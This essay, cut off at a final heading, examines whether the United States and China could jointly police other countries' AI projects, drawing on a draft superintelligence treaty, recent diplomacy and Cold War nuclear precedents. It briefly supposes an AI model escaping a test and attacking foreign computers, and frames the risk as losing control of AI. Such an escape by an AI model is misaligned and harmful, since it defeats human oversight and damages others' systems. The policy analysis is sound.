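# Could the United States and China Trust Each Other Enough to Police Other Countries' AI Projects Together?

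## What would it mean for the United States and China to police other AI projects together?

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems. Some researchers fear a loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. They want both governments to agree on a freeze, a halt to AI development beyond a set level of capability or computing power. But a freeze in only these two countries would not hold for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025,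 but even if they are far off, a pause only delays the problem if anyone else keeps going. So Washington and Beijing would have to stop projects in other countries as well as their own.

Joint enforcement means the United States and China acting together, or splitting the work, to make third parties obey limits on AI. A third party is any government, company or group, other than the US and Chinese governments, whose AI project the two might want to stop or limit. It could be a Gulf state with a very large data centre or a criminal gang running a stolen model. Firms inside the two countries, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, are a special case because each government can restrict its own firms under its own laws.

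Joint enforcement would require each government to keep to the agreed limits itself (restraint) and to work to make others keep to them (enforcement effort). Suppose the two agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size, and then a company in a country friendly to Beijing starts building a data centre big enough to do it. China could keep all its own labs under the limit and still do nothing about the data centre. The United States could do the same for a company in an allied country. Either government would then wreck the arrangement without breaking the limits itself.

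Trust here means a belief about what the partner prefers. A trustworthy state would rather cooperate than cheat as long as its partner cooperates, while an exploiter would rather cheat a cooperating partner. Neither government can be certain what the other prefers, so each can only judge how likely the other is to be trustworthy. That judgment can also vary by task. American officials might feel fairly sure that China would warn them about a runaway model, but also fairly sure that it would never cut off chips to a government friendly to Beijing.

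### Levels of partnership

The least demanding form of partnership is the incident alert, in which one government tells the other that something has gone wrong, for instance that a model has escaped from a test and is attacking foreign computers. The sender must trust the receiver not to exploit the admission, and the receiver must trust that the warning is honest. Misplaced trust usually does little harm. But if a state has come to rely on its partner's warnings and watches less closely itself, the partner's failure to warn it does real harm.

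Sharing intelligence is harder. The two countries' services would pool what they know about third parties' projects, such as who is buying chips and where a new data centre draws its power. Each would have to trust the other to pass on bad news about its friends as well as its enemies. Each would also have to trust the other not to tip off the target or use its reports to identify the satellite or informant behind them.

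The next step is denial, in which both countries refuse to supply a project with AI chips, rented computing power or access to their models. From this step on, a country can lose money and influence by wrongly trusting its partner. If one country refuses and the other keeps selling, the customer switches suppliers and becomes the seller's client, meaning a state or firm that depends on it for chips, models, money or protection. Each country therefore has to believe that the other is turning away business it could easily have had.

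Sanctions extend the pressure beyond AI to a country's trade, bank assets and travel. They also hurt the state that imposes them, often for years. So the United States and China each have to believe that the other will keep accepting that harm after public attention fades, even when the target is a government the other likes.

The most extreme options are cyber and military operations, such as sabotaging a training run, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. With alerts, intelligence and denial, each side's main worry is that its partner will do too little, but a partner using force may do too much. A state that stands by while its rival strikes a third country has to believe that the rival's real target is the AI project, that the rival will stop when the project stops, and that it is not practising for a strike on the state standing by. If that belief is wrong, the result could be war.

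Letting the other country act against an AI project takes less trust than helping it do so. A government might tolerate a strike on a project even if it would never have shared a satellite photograph of it. Much of the drafting in the most detailed proposal depends on this distinction.

### The fullest design so far

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, published a complete draft agreement in November 2025. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some 2025 models had already exceeded. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.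 Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored site.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run all this. Other states could join the agreement, and the Council could later admit some of them as members. Every active decision would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body that tracks chips and reviews training runs. Either power could therefore block an inspection of itself or one of its client states. To partly offset this, both would conduct independent verification, and the technical body would have to give each of them everything it learned, unfiltered.

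Under Article I, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent superintelligence in countries that have not signed. Scher and colleagues point out that this goes further than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose first article only forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others get the bomb. But the word "or" means the clause requires very little, since the United States or China could comply just by staying out of the other's way.

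The demands also differ across the levels. Denial is compulsory, so members must keep non-members from owning or operating chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Intelligence work is voluntary under Article X, which encourages members to help find dangerous projects in non-member countries. Scher and colleagues see no need to require this help, because superintelligence would gravely threaten every member, and each already has strong reason to watch anyone able to build it. They add that giving the technical body a self-sufficient intelligence service of its own would be unprecedented. Article XI lets the Council call for sanctions against a member that has broken the rules, while Article XII includes sanctions against everyone else as something to try before force.

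Article XII of the draft would need the most trust. It lets a member state take "Protective Actions" as a last resort if there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation as a pretext for taking territory or toppling a government. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

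Two features of this article would worry a suspicious government. First, a state can act without a prior vote of the Council, which reviews the operation for compliance. The United States and China both sit on the Council, and it decides by consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. Second, the article allows action against members. As written, it would let either power bomb the other's data centre and then cite the agreement. Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, and that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent and harder to abuse. That is a fair point about deterrence, but it would do little to reassure a government that is unsure whether to believe its rival's "credible evidence".

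The design relies mostly on verification to make up for low trust. It uses chip tracking, inspectors, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers to check that each power is restraining its own AI work. But apart from a general complaints procedure, it gives either power very little way to see how hard the other is working against outsiders. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition frightened enough of superintelligence would want to enforce the limits. They concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was anywhere near frightened enough, and they suggest starting with confidence-building measures and building up in stages.

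### What the two governments have agreed

The actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the poor result to the United States sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and to the conversation drifting into trade. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had done so, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither country's policy depended on the other's, so the two sides only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. Such an agreement requires almost no trust because each side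 would practise the same restraint without it.

More than two years then went by without another official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called that remarkable given the growing number of incidents with advanced models. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the idea was revived by Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown security holes in software. The company withheld the model from the public and shared it with selected organisations so they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

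President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. On 14 May, Lawder reported for Reuters that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent also claimed that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. The protocol is the only item in the year's talks that is directly about third parties. It would count as denial if it included duties to withhold models, but there is no public sign of that so far. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the official American list of outcomes, covers goods from Boeing aircraft to poultry but doesn't mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is much less than a protocol. None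 of this supports the reports on some news-aggregation sites of a signed US–China AI accord in January or May 2026.

A protocol of that kind would also be difficult to put into practice because criminals can get many models without stealing them. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them, and the Trump administration encourages American developers to release such models too. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to make demands about open-weight models, because Beijing would see them as an attempt to hobble Chinese companies. They would limit the dialogue to an exchange of technical methods. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst they cite, hopes it will go further and set red lines on several dangers, including the use of AI by third parties and non-state actors. On the Chinese side, an expert named Teng told China Daily in June that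 cooperation could stick to shared risks such as attacks by non-state groups.

Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that both sides were preparing for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with Bessent leading for the Americans. Xi then came to Washington for a summit on 24 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits". They also agreed on a communication channel for incidents, which China's foreign ministry confirmed in its own statement (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* ("Xi Jinping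 holds talks with US President Trump"; 李 and 颜, 2026), Xi proposes that the two countries jointly guard against the misuse of AI. His proposal is closer to joint enforcement than the American wording, though he named no targets and no means.

The channel is for incident alerts, and it covers only some incidents. In EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent describes each side promptly warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models, which may exclude third parties' projects entirely. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. By mid-November, EconoTimes could still find no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic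 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods could help each country restrain its own developers, but it does not commit either country to any action against a third party.

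When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI as a drag on innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping the technology under human control, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the fullest account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement broadens the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to military action in general. Like that statement, it is a promise of restraint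 by the two countries' own armed forces and places no demands on other countries, so it does not fit any of the levels of joint enforcement.

In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The United States is thus using chip controls, the world's most developed tool for denying others advanced AI, against its prospective partner. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", said that attackers were using them, and described America's lead as the best defence. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they already have tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce to discuss.

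## Did the United States and the Soviet Union manage to police nuclear programs together?

The United States and China have never stopped another country's AI project together, so the closest precedent comes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials tried and failed to get Soviet help against China's nuclear program. By the end of the 1970s, the two superpowers had written a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreed on rules for exporting nuclear technology, and cooperated over a suspected nuclear test site in South Africa. Relations had improved somewhat by then, but what the two countries asked of each other had changed more.

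### The approach to Moscow in 1963

Mao Zedong decided in January 1955 that China would build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped until 1959, when the aid agreement began to break down. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces the American response using declassified records. President John F. Kennedy raised the Chinese program with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest. By January 1963 Kennedy was more worried. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". On 22 January Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the nuclear test ban talks with Moscow was to "halt or delay" a Chinese bomb. He believed the Russians were as keen as he was to use a treaty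 to put pressure on China.

The next day Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, suggested a trade. He and the Soviet leaders all dreaded a nuclear-armed Germany. A test ban and an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons could deal with both Germany and China. Then, he wrote, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities.

In February Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to get China to accept a test ban. They answered on 29 April with options ranging from diplomacy and propaganda to sabotage, blockades, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon on a single target. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called open force "unrealistic" because China might hit back, and even if it signed, it might not keep its word. The chiefs thought the odds would be much better with Moscow's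 help or approval, which could "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence". Presumably they wanted Soviet support more to end China's hope of Soviet protection than to gain the help of Soviet bombers. But they doubted that Moscow would agree. Burr and Richelson (2001) point out in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* that the chiefs also overestimated how much influence Moscow still had in Beijing.

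Over lunch on 17 May, Bundy nevertheless proposed a "private and serious exchange of views" on the Chinese program to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin refused to discuss China and objected instead to the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO control that would have given West Germany and other allies without nuclear weapons a say in using the missiles. He said the plan did not make it any easier for his government to deal with China's nuclear ambitions.

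American officials saw the Multilateral Force as a way to prevent a German bomb. Bundy told Dobrynin that it would bind West Germany to NATO and keep nationalists there in check. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had already assured the ambassador that no national government could fire the missiles on its own, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin*. The Soviets were not persuaded. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Undated, untitled memorandum on Soviet-US Negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1963), a paper from Czechoslovak Communist Party files, indicates that Moscow's key goal at about this time was to keep West Germany from any control over nuclear weapons. From that point of view, the United States was asking for help in disarming China while it prepared to arm West Germany.

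In June, Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants, wrote a paper called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("CHICOM" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). It set out a series of joint moves, starting with political persuasion led by Moscow and ending with "jointly conducted U.S.-Soviet air strikes" on a small number of Chinese sites. Barber thought Moscow would not cooperate unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the Multilateral Force.

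The idea also came up at a White House meeting on 21 June. According to a diary entry quoted in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014), William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the two powers could handle the Chinese if they got together, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Burr takes this to mean a bombing, and wonders how anyone could have passed off an attack so deep inside China as an accident. When Foster raised cooperation against China that month, Kennedy asked about giving up the Multilateral Force as part of a deal. Bundy saw the force as a bargaining point. Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved, and Kennedy did not press the matter.

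Harriman left for Moscow in July to ask the Soviets for a large favour, apparently without authority to offer the one thing they had asked for. The favour wasn't the main purpose of his trip. He and the British foreign secretary agreed in London on the way to put the test ban first and the spread of nuclear weapons second, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department of State*. On 15 July Kennedy cabled him to explore Khrushchev's "willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" against the Chinese program. The second option required much less trust than the joint strikes in Barber's paper, since Khrushchev would only have had to stand aside.

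Khrushchev would not discuss either. Partway through the visit, Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* that Khrushchev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had "brushed subject off" when he brought up the spread of nuclear weapons. Harriman proposed to play it down from then on, because he expected that if he pressed, the Soviets would bring up the Multilateral Force and American nuclear weapons in Europe, and he would have to retreat.

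Khrushchev told Harriman that he could not agree to isolate China as long as France also refused to join the test ban. He denied that a nuclear-armed China would threaten the Soviet Union, and he predicted that the bomb would make Beijing "more restrained", because those without nuclear weapons shouted loudest. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) notes that he would not even admit to being worried about the Chinese program. Burr and Richelson think he also had a reason he could not give, which was that his standing in the communist world would have been badly damaged if word had leaked that he was discussing action against a fellow communist state with the Americans. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks with the Soviet party, and the quarrel dismayed some Soviet leaders.

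He probably was worried. In September, Thomas Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, judged that the Soviet leadership was clearly against a Chinese bomb. Hughes (1963), in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, based this on the public quarrel between the Soviet Union and China that followed the test ban. Kennedy was roughly right about Soviet preferences, but he wrongly assumed that a government that wanted a project stopped would help its rival stop it.

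Moscow was willing to put some pressure on China, as long as it could do so in public and without force. Harriman came to suspect that Khrushchev wanted the test ban partly to isolate China as the one country refusing to join. A foreign editor of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* told him that all 130 or so countries should sign, so that poorer countries, above all in Africa, would turn against Beijing. In October Gromyko told Kennedy that an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons would make China's political position "more difficult and delicate". But the two governments were still arguing over their clients, and that same month Rusk told Gromyko that the Soviet Union had slept with China and so couldn't complain about the Americans "holding the hand of Miss Germany".

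Historians disagree about whether Kennedy ever meant to use force. Bundy later dismissed the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The historian Lawrence Freedman argues that Kennedy had no specific idea in mind and wasn't really pressing for a strike. Gordon Chang, who first documented the episode in 1988, and Burr and Richelson think he wanted to discuss joint action that could have included an attack. The cable to Harriman mentions only "action", which could mean almost anything. But on 31 July, four days after Harriman reported Khrushchev's refusal, a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb China's nuclear facilities with conventional weapons. That request and Barber's paper make it hard to believe that force was never considered. It is unclear whether Kennedy would have ordered an attack, and he was killed before anyone had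 finished a careful study of one.

### Another refusal in 1964

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, completed that study in April 1964. He thought an attack might gain four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground, and that it might also miss something. The first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that American analysts had thought was far from ready. They had expected it to use plutonium from a reactor they believed they had found at Baotou. So a raid on Baotou alone, which officials had discussed with Taiwan, would have left the enrichment plant standing.

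Johnson thought the rest of the world might accept an attack if China had first committed open aggression, for example by sending troops into Laos or Vietnam. It might also accept one if most countries had signed arms control treaties and China was openly violating them. But no such treaties existed yet, and he expected China to test a bomb before they did. He thought Moscow was "highly unlikely" to agree even to stand aside.

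Not everyone in Washington wanted the Chinese program stopped. In an October 1963 paper, also published by Burr, State Department official Helmut Sonnenfeldt argued that the United States should strengthen the weaker of the two communist powers to keep their quarrel going, and that a modest Chinese force able to hit the Soviet Union but not the United States might even be useful. In any joint enforcement between rivals, a third party's project may similarly threaten one partner much more than the other, and the less threatened partner may quietly prefer to let it continue.

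In the autumn of 1964 the Americans tried again. Satellite photographs had revealed a test site at Lop Nur, in western China. On 11 September Dobrynin told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts did not accept this, because they thought their own evidence, on balance, still pointed to a test after the end of the year, unless China had a reactor they had missed. Dobrynin was right. Soviet engineers had worked on the Chinese program, so his government may have had better information, but the Americans had no way to check what he told them.

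On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers agreed that letting China test would be better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They still wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning to China, or even "a possible agreement to cooperate in preventive military action". Johnson approved. Ten days later Bundy again proposed a private talk to Dobrynin, in almost the same words he had used in May 1963. This time Dobrynin freely admitted how deep the split with China was, and he blamed Mao's megalomania. But he took a Chinese bomb for granted. He said it had "no importance" against the Soviet Union or the United States, and that its psychological effect in Asia didn't matter to his government. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

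### Moscow asks in 1969

Five years later, the Soviets were the ones who approached the Americans. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) collects the American documents. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops killed about fifty Soviet soldiers on a disputed river island, and fighting continued along the border into the summer. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities.

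The State Department treated the question as a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed and wrote in the margin of a memo that "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly." It is still unclear whether Davydov was testing the reaction to a real plan, helping to frighten China into negotiating about the border, or both.

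American officials and advisers disagreed about whether a Soviet attack on China would be bad. William Hyland of Kissinger's staff argued that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. A group of academic consultants told the State Department that an attack would destabilise Asia and Europe and inflame Chinese nationalism. They also worried that Beijing would suspect the Americans of quietly supporting Moscow, and advised the government to "avoid any whiff of collusion". A senior official repeated the point in a public speech a few days later.

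Nixon and Kissinger also kept their distance because they wanted better relations with China, partly to gain leverage over the Soviet Union. They were already passing friendly messages to Beijing through Pakistan and Romania. In September Kissinger warned Nixon that the Soviets might be "using us to generate an impression" of secret consultations, and proposed that American diplomats publicly deplore reports of a planned Soviet strike. By October the danger had passed and the Soviets and Chinese were about to start border talks. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the French ambassador he had noticed that the United States had refused to make the quarrel worse.

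In 1963 Khrushchev worried about what other communists would think if he plotted with the Americans against China. In 1969 the Americans worried about what China would think if they seemed to plot with Moscow. Each time, the government that was approached valued its relations with others more than it valued stopping a Chinese bomb. The 1969 case also shows that a state can intimidate its target by asking a rival for help, so even listening to the proposal may harm the rival. If Beijing asked Washington today how it would react to a strike on another country's data centre, American officials would have to wonder whether Beijing was asking partly so that the other country would hear about it.

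### The treaty, the exporters and the Kalahari

While the two governments repeatedly failed to agree on China, they made progress on other countries' nuclear programs. The main obstacle to agreement there was the Multilateral Force. Few American allies were enthusiastic about it, and a committee that Lyndon Johnson had set up after China's nuclear test also raised awkward questions about it. Johnson stopped pushing the plan at the end of 1964, and his administration abandoned it within two years.

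Soviet officials kept checking that West Germany would not get a role in a shared nuclear force. In January 1967, Yuli Vorontsov of the Soviet embassy invited an American arms control lawyer to lunch. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Other Arms Control Matters* (1967), he was concerned about press reports that West Germany wanted to take part in a future European nuclear force. The Soviets seem to have wanted to be sure that the treaty then under negotiation would not allow this.

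The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. States that had nuclear weapons promised not to hand them over to anyone, and the others promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, as *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, explains, the others kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards eliminating their own arsenals. West Germany signed in November 1969, which gave Moscow most of what it had been asking for since 1963. The United States got less of what it wanted. Rusk had said in December 1963 that American interest in such an agreement was 95 per cent "because of Communist China", but China tested its bomb before the treaty was ready, and the treaty recognised it as one of the five nuclear powers.

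The treaty also allowed each superpower to pressure its own allies. Most of the successes that Bell (2023) lists for American policy involved countries friendly to the United States, such as West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common rules. By 1978 the group had grown to fifteen and had published a list of items that members would sell only if the buyer promised not to make nuclear explosives and accepted inspections. The two superpowers were cooperating to deny these items to buyers who refused the conditions. An exporter that turned a customer away risked losing the sale to a competitor, and the shared list reduced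 that risk. The hardest arguments were among Western countries, because France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium and West Germany was selling Brazil enrichment technology.

The best-known case of direct cooperation began on 6 August 1977, when the Soviet government told the White House that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Soviet satellites had spotted the site. American analysts reached the same conclusion within days from their own photographs. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany then pressed South Africa to stop. On 23 August President Jimmy Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to carry out a test, and South Africa abandoned the site.

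This worked with very little trust. Moscow risked almost nothing by giving the warning, because it had no diplomatic relations with South Africa. It could also embarrass the West by exposing the program, since South Africa was a white-minority state on good terms with several Western countries. The Americans did not have to rely on the Soviets' word, as they would have had to with Dobrynin's warning in 1964. And the pressure came from governments with some influence over South Africa, such as France, which was building the country's first nuclear power station. But the success was only partial, because South Africa kept its enrichment plant and secretly built six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990.

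### Collusion and its limits

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), is the fullest attempt to explain why this cooperation worked. Coe and Vaynman argue that two common explanations of how the world limits the spread of nuclear weapons are both needed. One is that the superpowers run a cartel that forces everyone else to comply, and the other is that countries without nuclear weapons comply voluntarily as part of a grand bargain. Some states will comply only if the superpowers act together to coerce them, but the superpowers lack the resources to coerce everyone, so most states have to comply willingly.

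Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' joint coercion "collusion". In *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of scholars' reviews, Maddux and Macdonald highlight two reasons for it. The superpowers share the burden of enforcement, and they protect themselves from exploitation. If one superpower kept its friends from getting the bomb while the other armed its own, the first would be worse off than if neither had tried. Coe and Vaynman think both governments learned the value of cooperating by watching France build a bomb and loosen its ties to NATO, and China build one and become a rival of the Soviet Union. Their evidence comes from the negotiation and enforcement of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or comply. They conclude that the arrangements greatly reduced the number of nuclear-armed states, contrary to what earlier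 studies had found.

The 1960s soundings fit this account fairly well. Dobrynin's objection to the Multilateral Force is what a government afraid of exploitation would say. There was no grand bargain in 1963, so an attack on China would have been heavy coercion without an agreed rule behind it. Robert Johnson had similarly written that other countries might accept force against China if it was openly defying worldwide treaties. As for learning from experience, Moscow had already quarrelled with China by 1963, but China had not yet tested a bomb.

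The Davydov episode is harder to reconcile with the theory. Both superpowers had signed the treaty by August 1969, and China had refused to join, yet the Americans did not consider joint action and worked to dispel any suspicion of it. China already had the bomb, so a defender of the theory could answer that it was too late to stop it, but the Americans were cautious mainly because China had become valuable as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. A theory in which the superpowers cooperate to keep other states down does not easily explain cases where one of them wants to win over a third state.

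Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who took part in the same reviews, objects instead that Coe and Vaynman give too much weight to France and China and too little to West Germany and the balance of power. In his view, the superpowers cooperated because the Soviet Union was catching up with the American arsenal. Each could by then destroy the other, so they had to accept the status quo and stabilise Europe. The Soviet side did bring up Germany repeatedly in conversations from 1963 to 1967, which supports at least the part of his argument about West Germany. In an essay on the history of arms control for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Cameron similarly describes it as partly a joint effort by the superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance that might otherwise have drawn them into war. If Nuti is right, a treaty alone may not be enough to make two rivals cooperate, and they may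 first have to feel equally vulnerable.

Nuti also notes that both the Kremlin and the White House put Cold War strategy ahead of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons when the two conflicted. Maddux and Macdonald describe how, when Israel, South Africa and Pakistan went ahead with their programs despite American pressure, Washington settled for persuading them to hide their weapons and not to test them. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's program but would "set that aside for the time being". Soviet troops were in neighbouring Afghanistan by the end of 1979, and the Americans needed Pakistan's help against them.

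The two superpowers did police other countries' nuclear programs together, but mostly the easier ones. China in 1963 was a huge country with a large army and a recent alliance with the Soviet Union. The later targets were smaller, had no bomb yet and mostly depended on the West, so Moscow gave up little by helping. The superpowers also used much milder tools. In terms of the levels of partnership for AI, they managed warnings, some shared intelligence and the denial of exports. They never attacked another country's nuclear program together, and it is hard to find a case where they came close.

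Washington also made a real concession about a client by giving up the Multilateral Force, which made a treaty possible. Kennedy probably would not have won joint action against China even if he had dropped the plan in 1963. Khrushchev had other reasons to refuse, and in September 1964 Dobrynin turned Bundy down by saying that a Chinese bomb did not matter much. But Harriman's telegram shows that he could hardly raise the subject while Washington was still pursuing the plan. For AI, the equivalent might be an American or Chinese plan to supply advanced chips or models to an ally that the other side fears. Either government may have to drop such a plan before the other will discuss third parties seriously.

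A common enemy or a common fear did not sustain the cooperation indefinitely. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that cooperation between the superpowers used to support the whole system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and that growing competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding it.

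The cooperation was also slow to start. More than five years passed between Bundy's first lunch with Dobrynin and the signing of the treaty, and China got its bomb in the second year. Scher and colleagues guess that a joint pause on AI might gain only a couple of years.

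## Could either side arm its clients or hide its own projects abroad?

The Soviet Union had almost nothing to lose by reporting South Africa's nuclear test site in 1977, because South Africa was not its ally. Joint enforcement gets much harder when the suspect is one partner's own client. A partner that wanted to cheat could then arm the client or hide its own projects there, while still appearing loyal to the partnership.

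One way to cheat is to shield a client. China could help the United States shut down a forbidden project in a country China cares little about, but let a friendly government buy extra chips or warn it before inspectors arrive. If nobody noticed, China would have a grateful friend with powerful AI, while America's friends had kept to the limits. The United States could do the same for an ally.

The other is covert outsourcing, in which a state moves its own forbidden work to a client's territory. An American company could stop a training run in Texas and restart it in an Arab Gulf state under a local company's name. Inspectors in Texas would find nothing wrong. If someone discovered the run, Washington could blame the local company and even offer to help punish it. Germany did something similar after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks or an air force,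 so its army secretly trained tank crews and pilots in the Soviet Union.

Arming a client and hiding a project abroad would both look a lot like ordinary business. The chips that train a dangerous model can also run a chatbot, so a large shipment to a client shows very little about what the client will do with it. Cloud services are even harder to interpret, because one company may own a data centre, another may run it, and a third may rent the chips on behalf of a customer it doesn't name. A patron can also sell a client access to a finished model under a normal contract. If a patron secretly trains its own model abroad, there is little to intercept at the border, because it can copy the model home over the internet.

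Sales records don't help much either. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 15 to about 22 per cent in the three years to 2026, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) ("Risks are rising for Chinese companies using South-East Asian computing power"). But more than 99 per cent of the equipment Nvidia bills to Singapore goes elsewhere. Nvidia says a billing address is not a delivery address and that none of this is illegal diversion to China. That may well be true, but nobody could confirm it from the sales figures.

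### Two patrons of Pakistan's bomb

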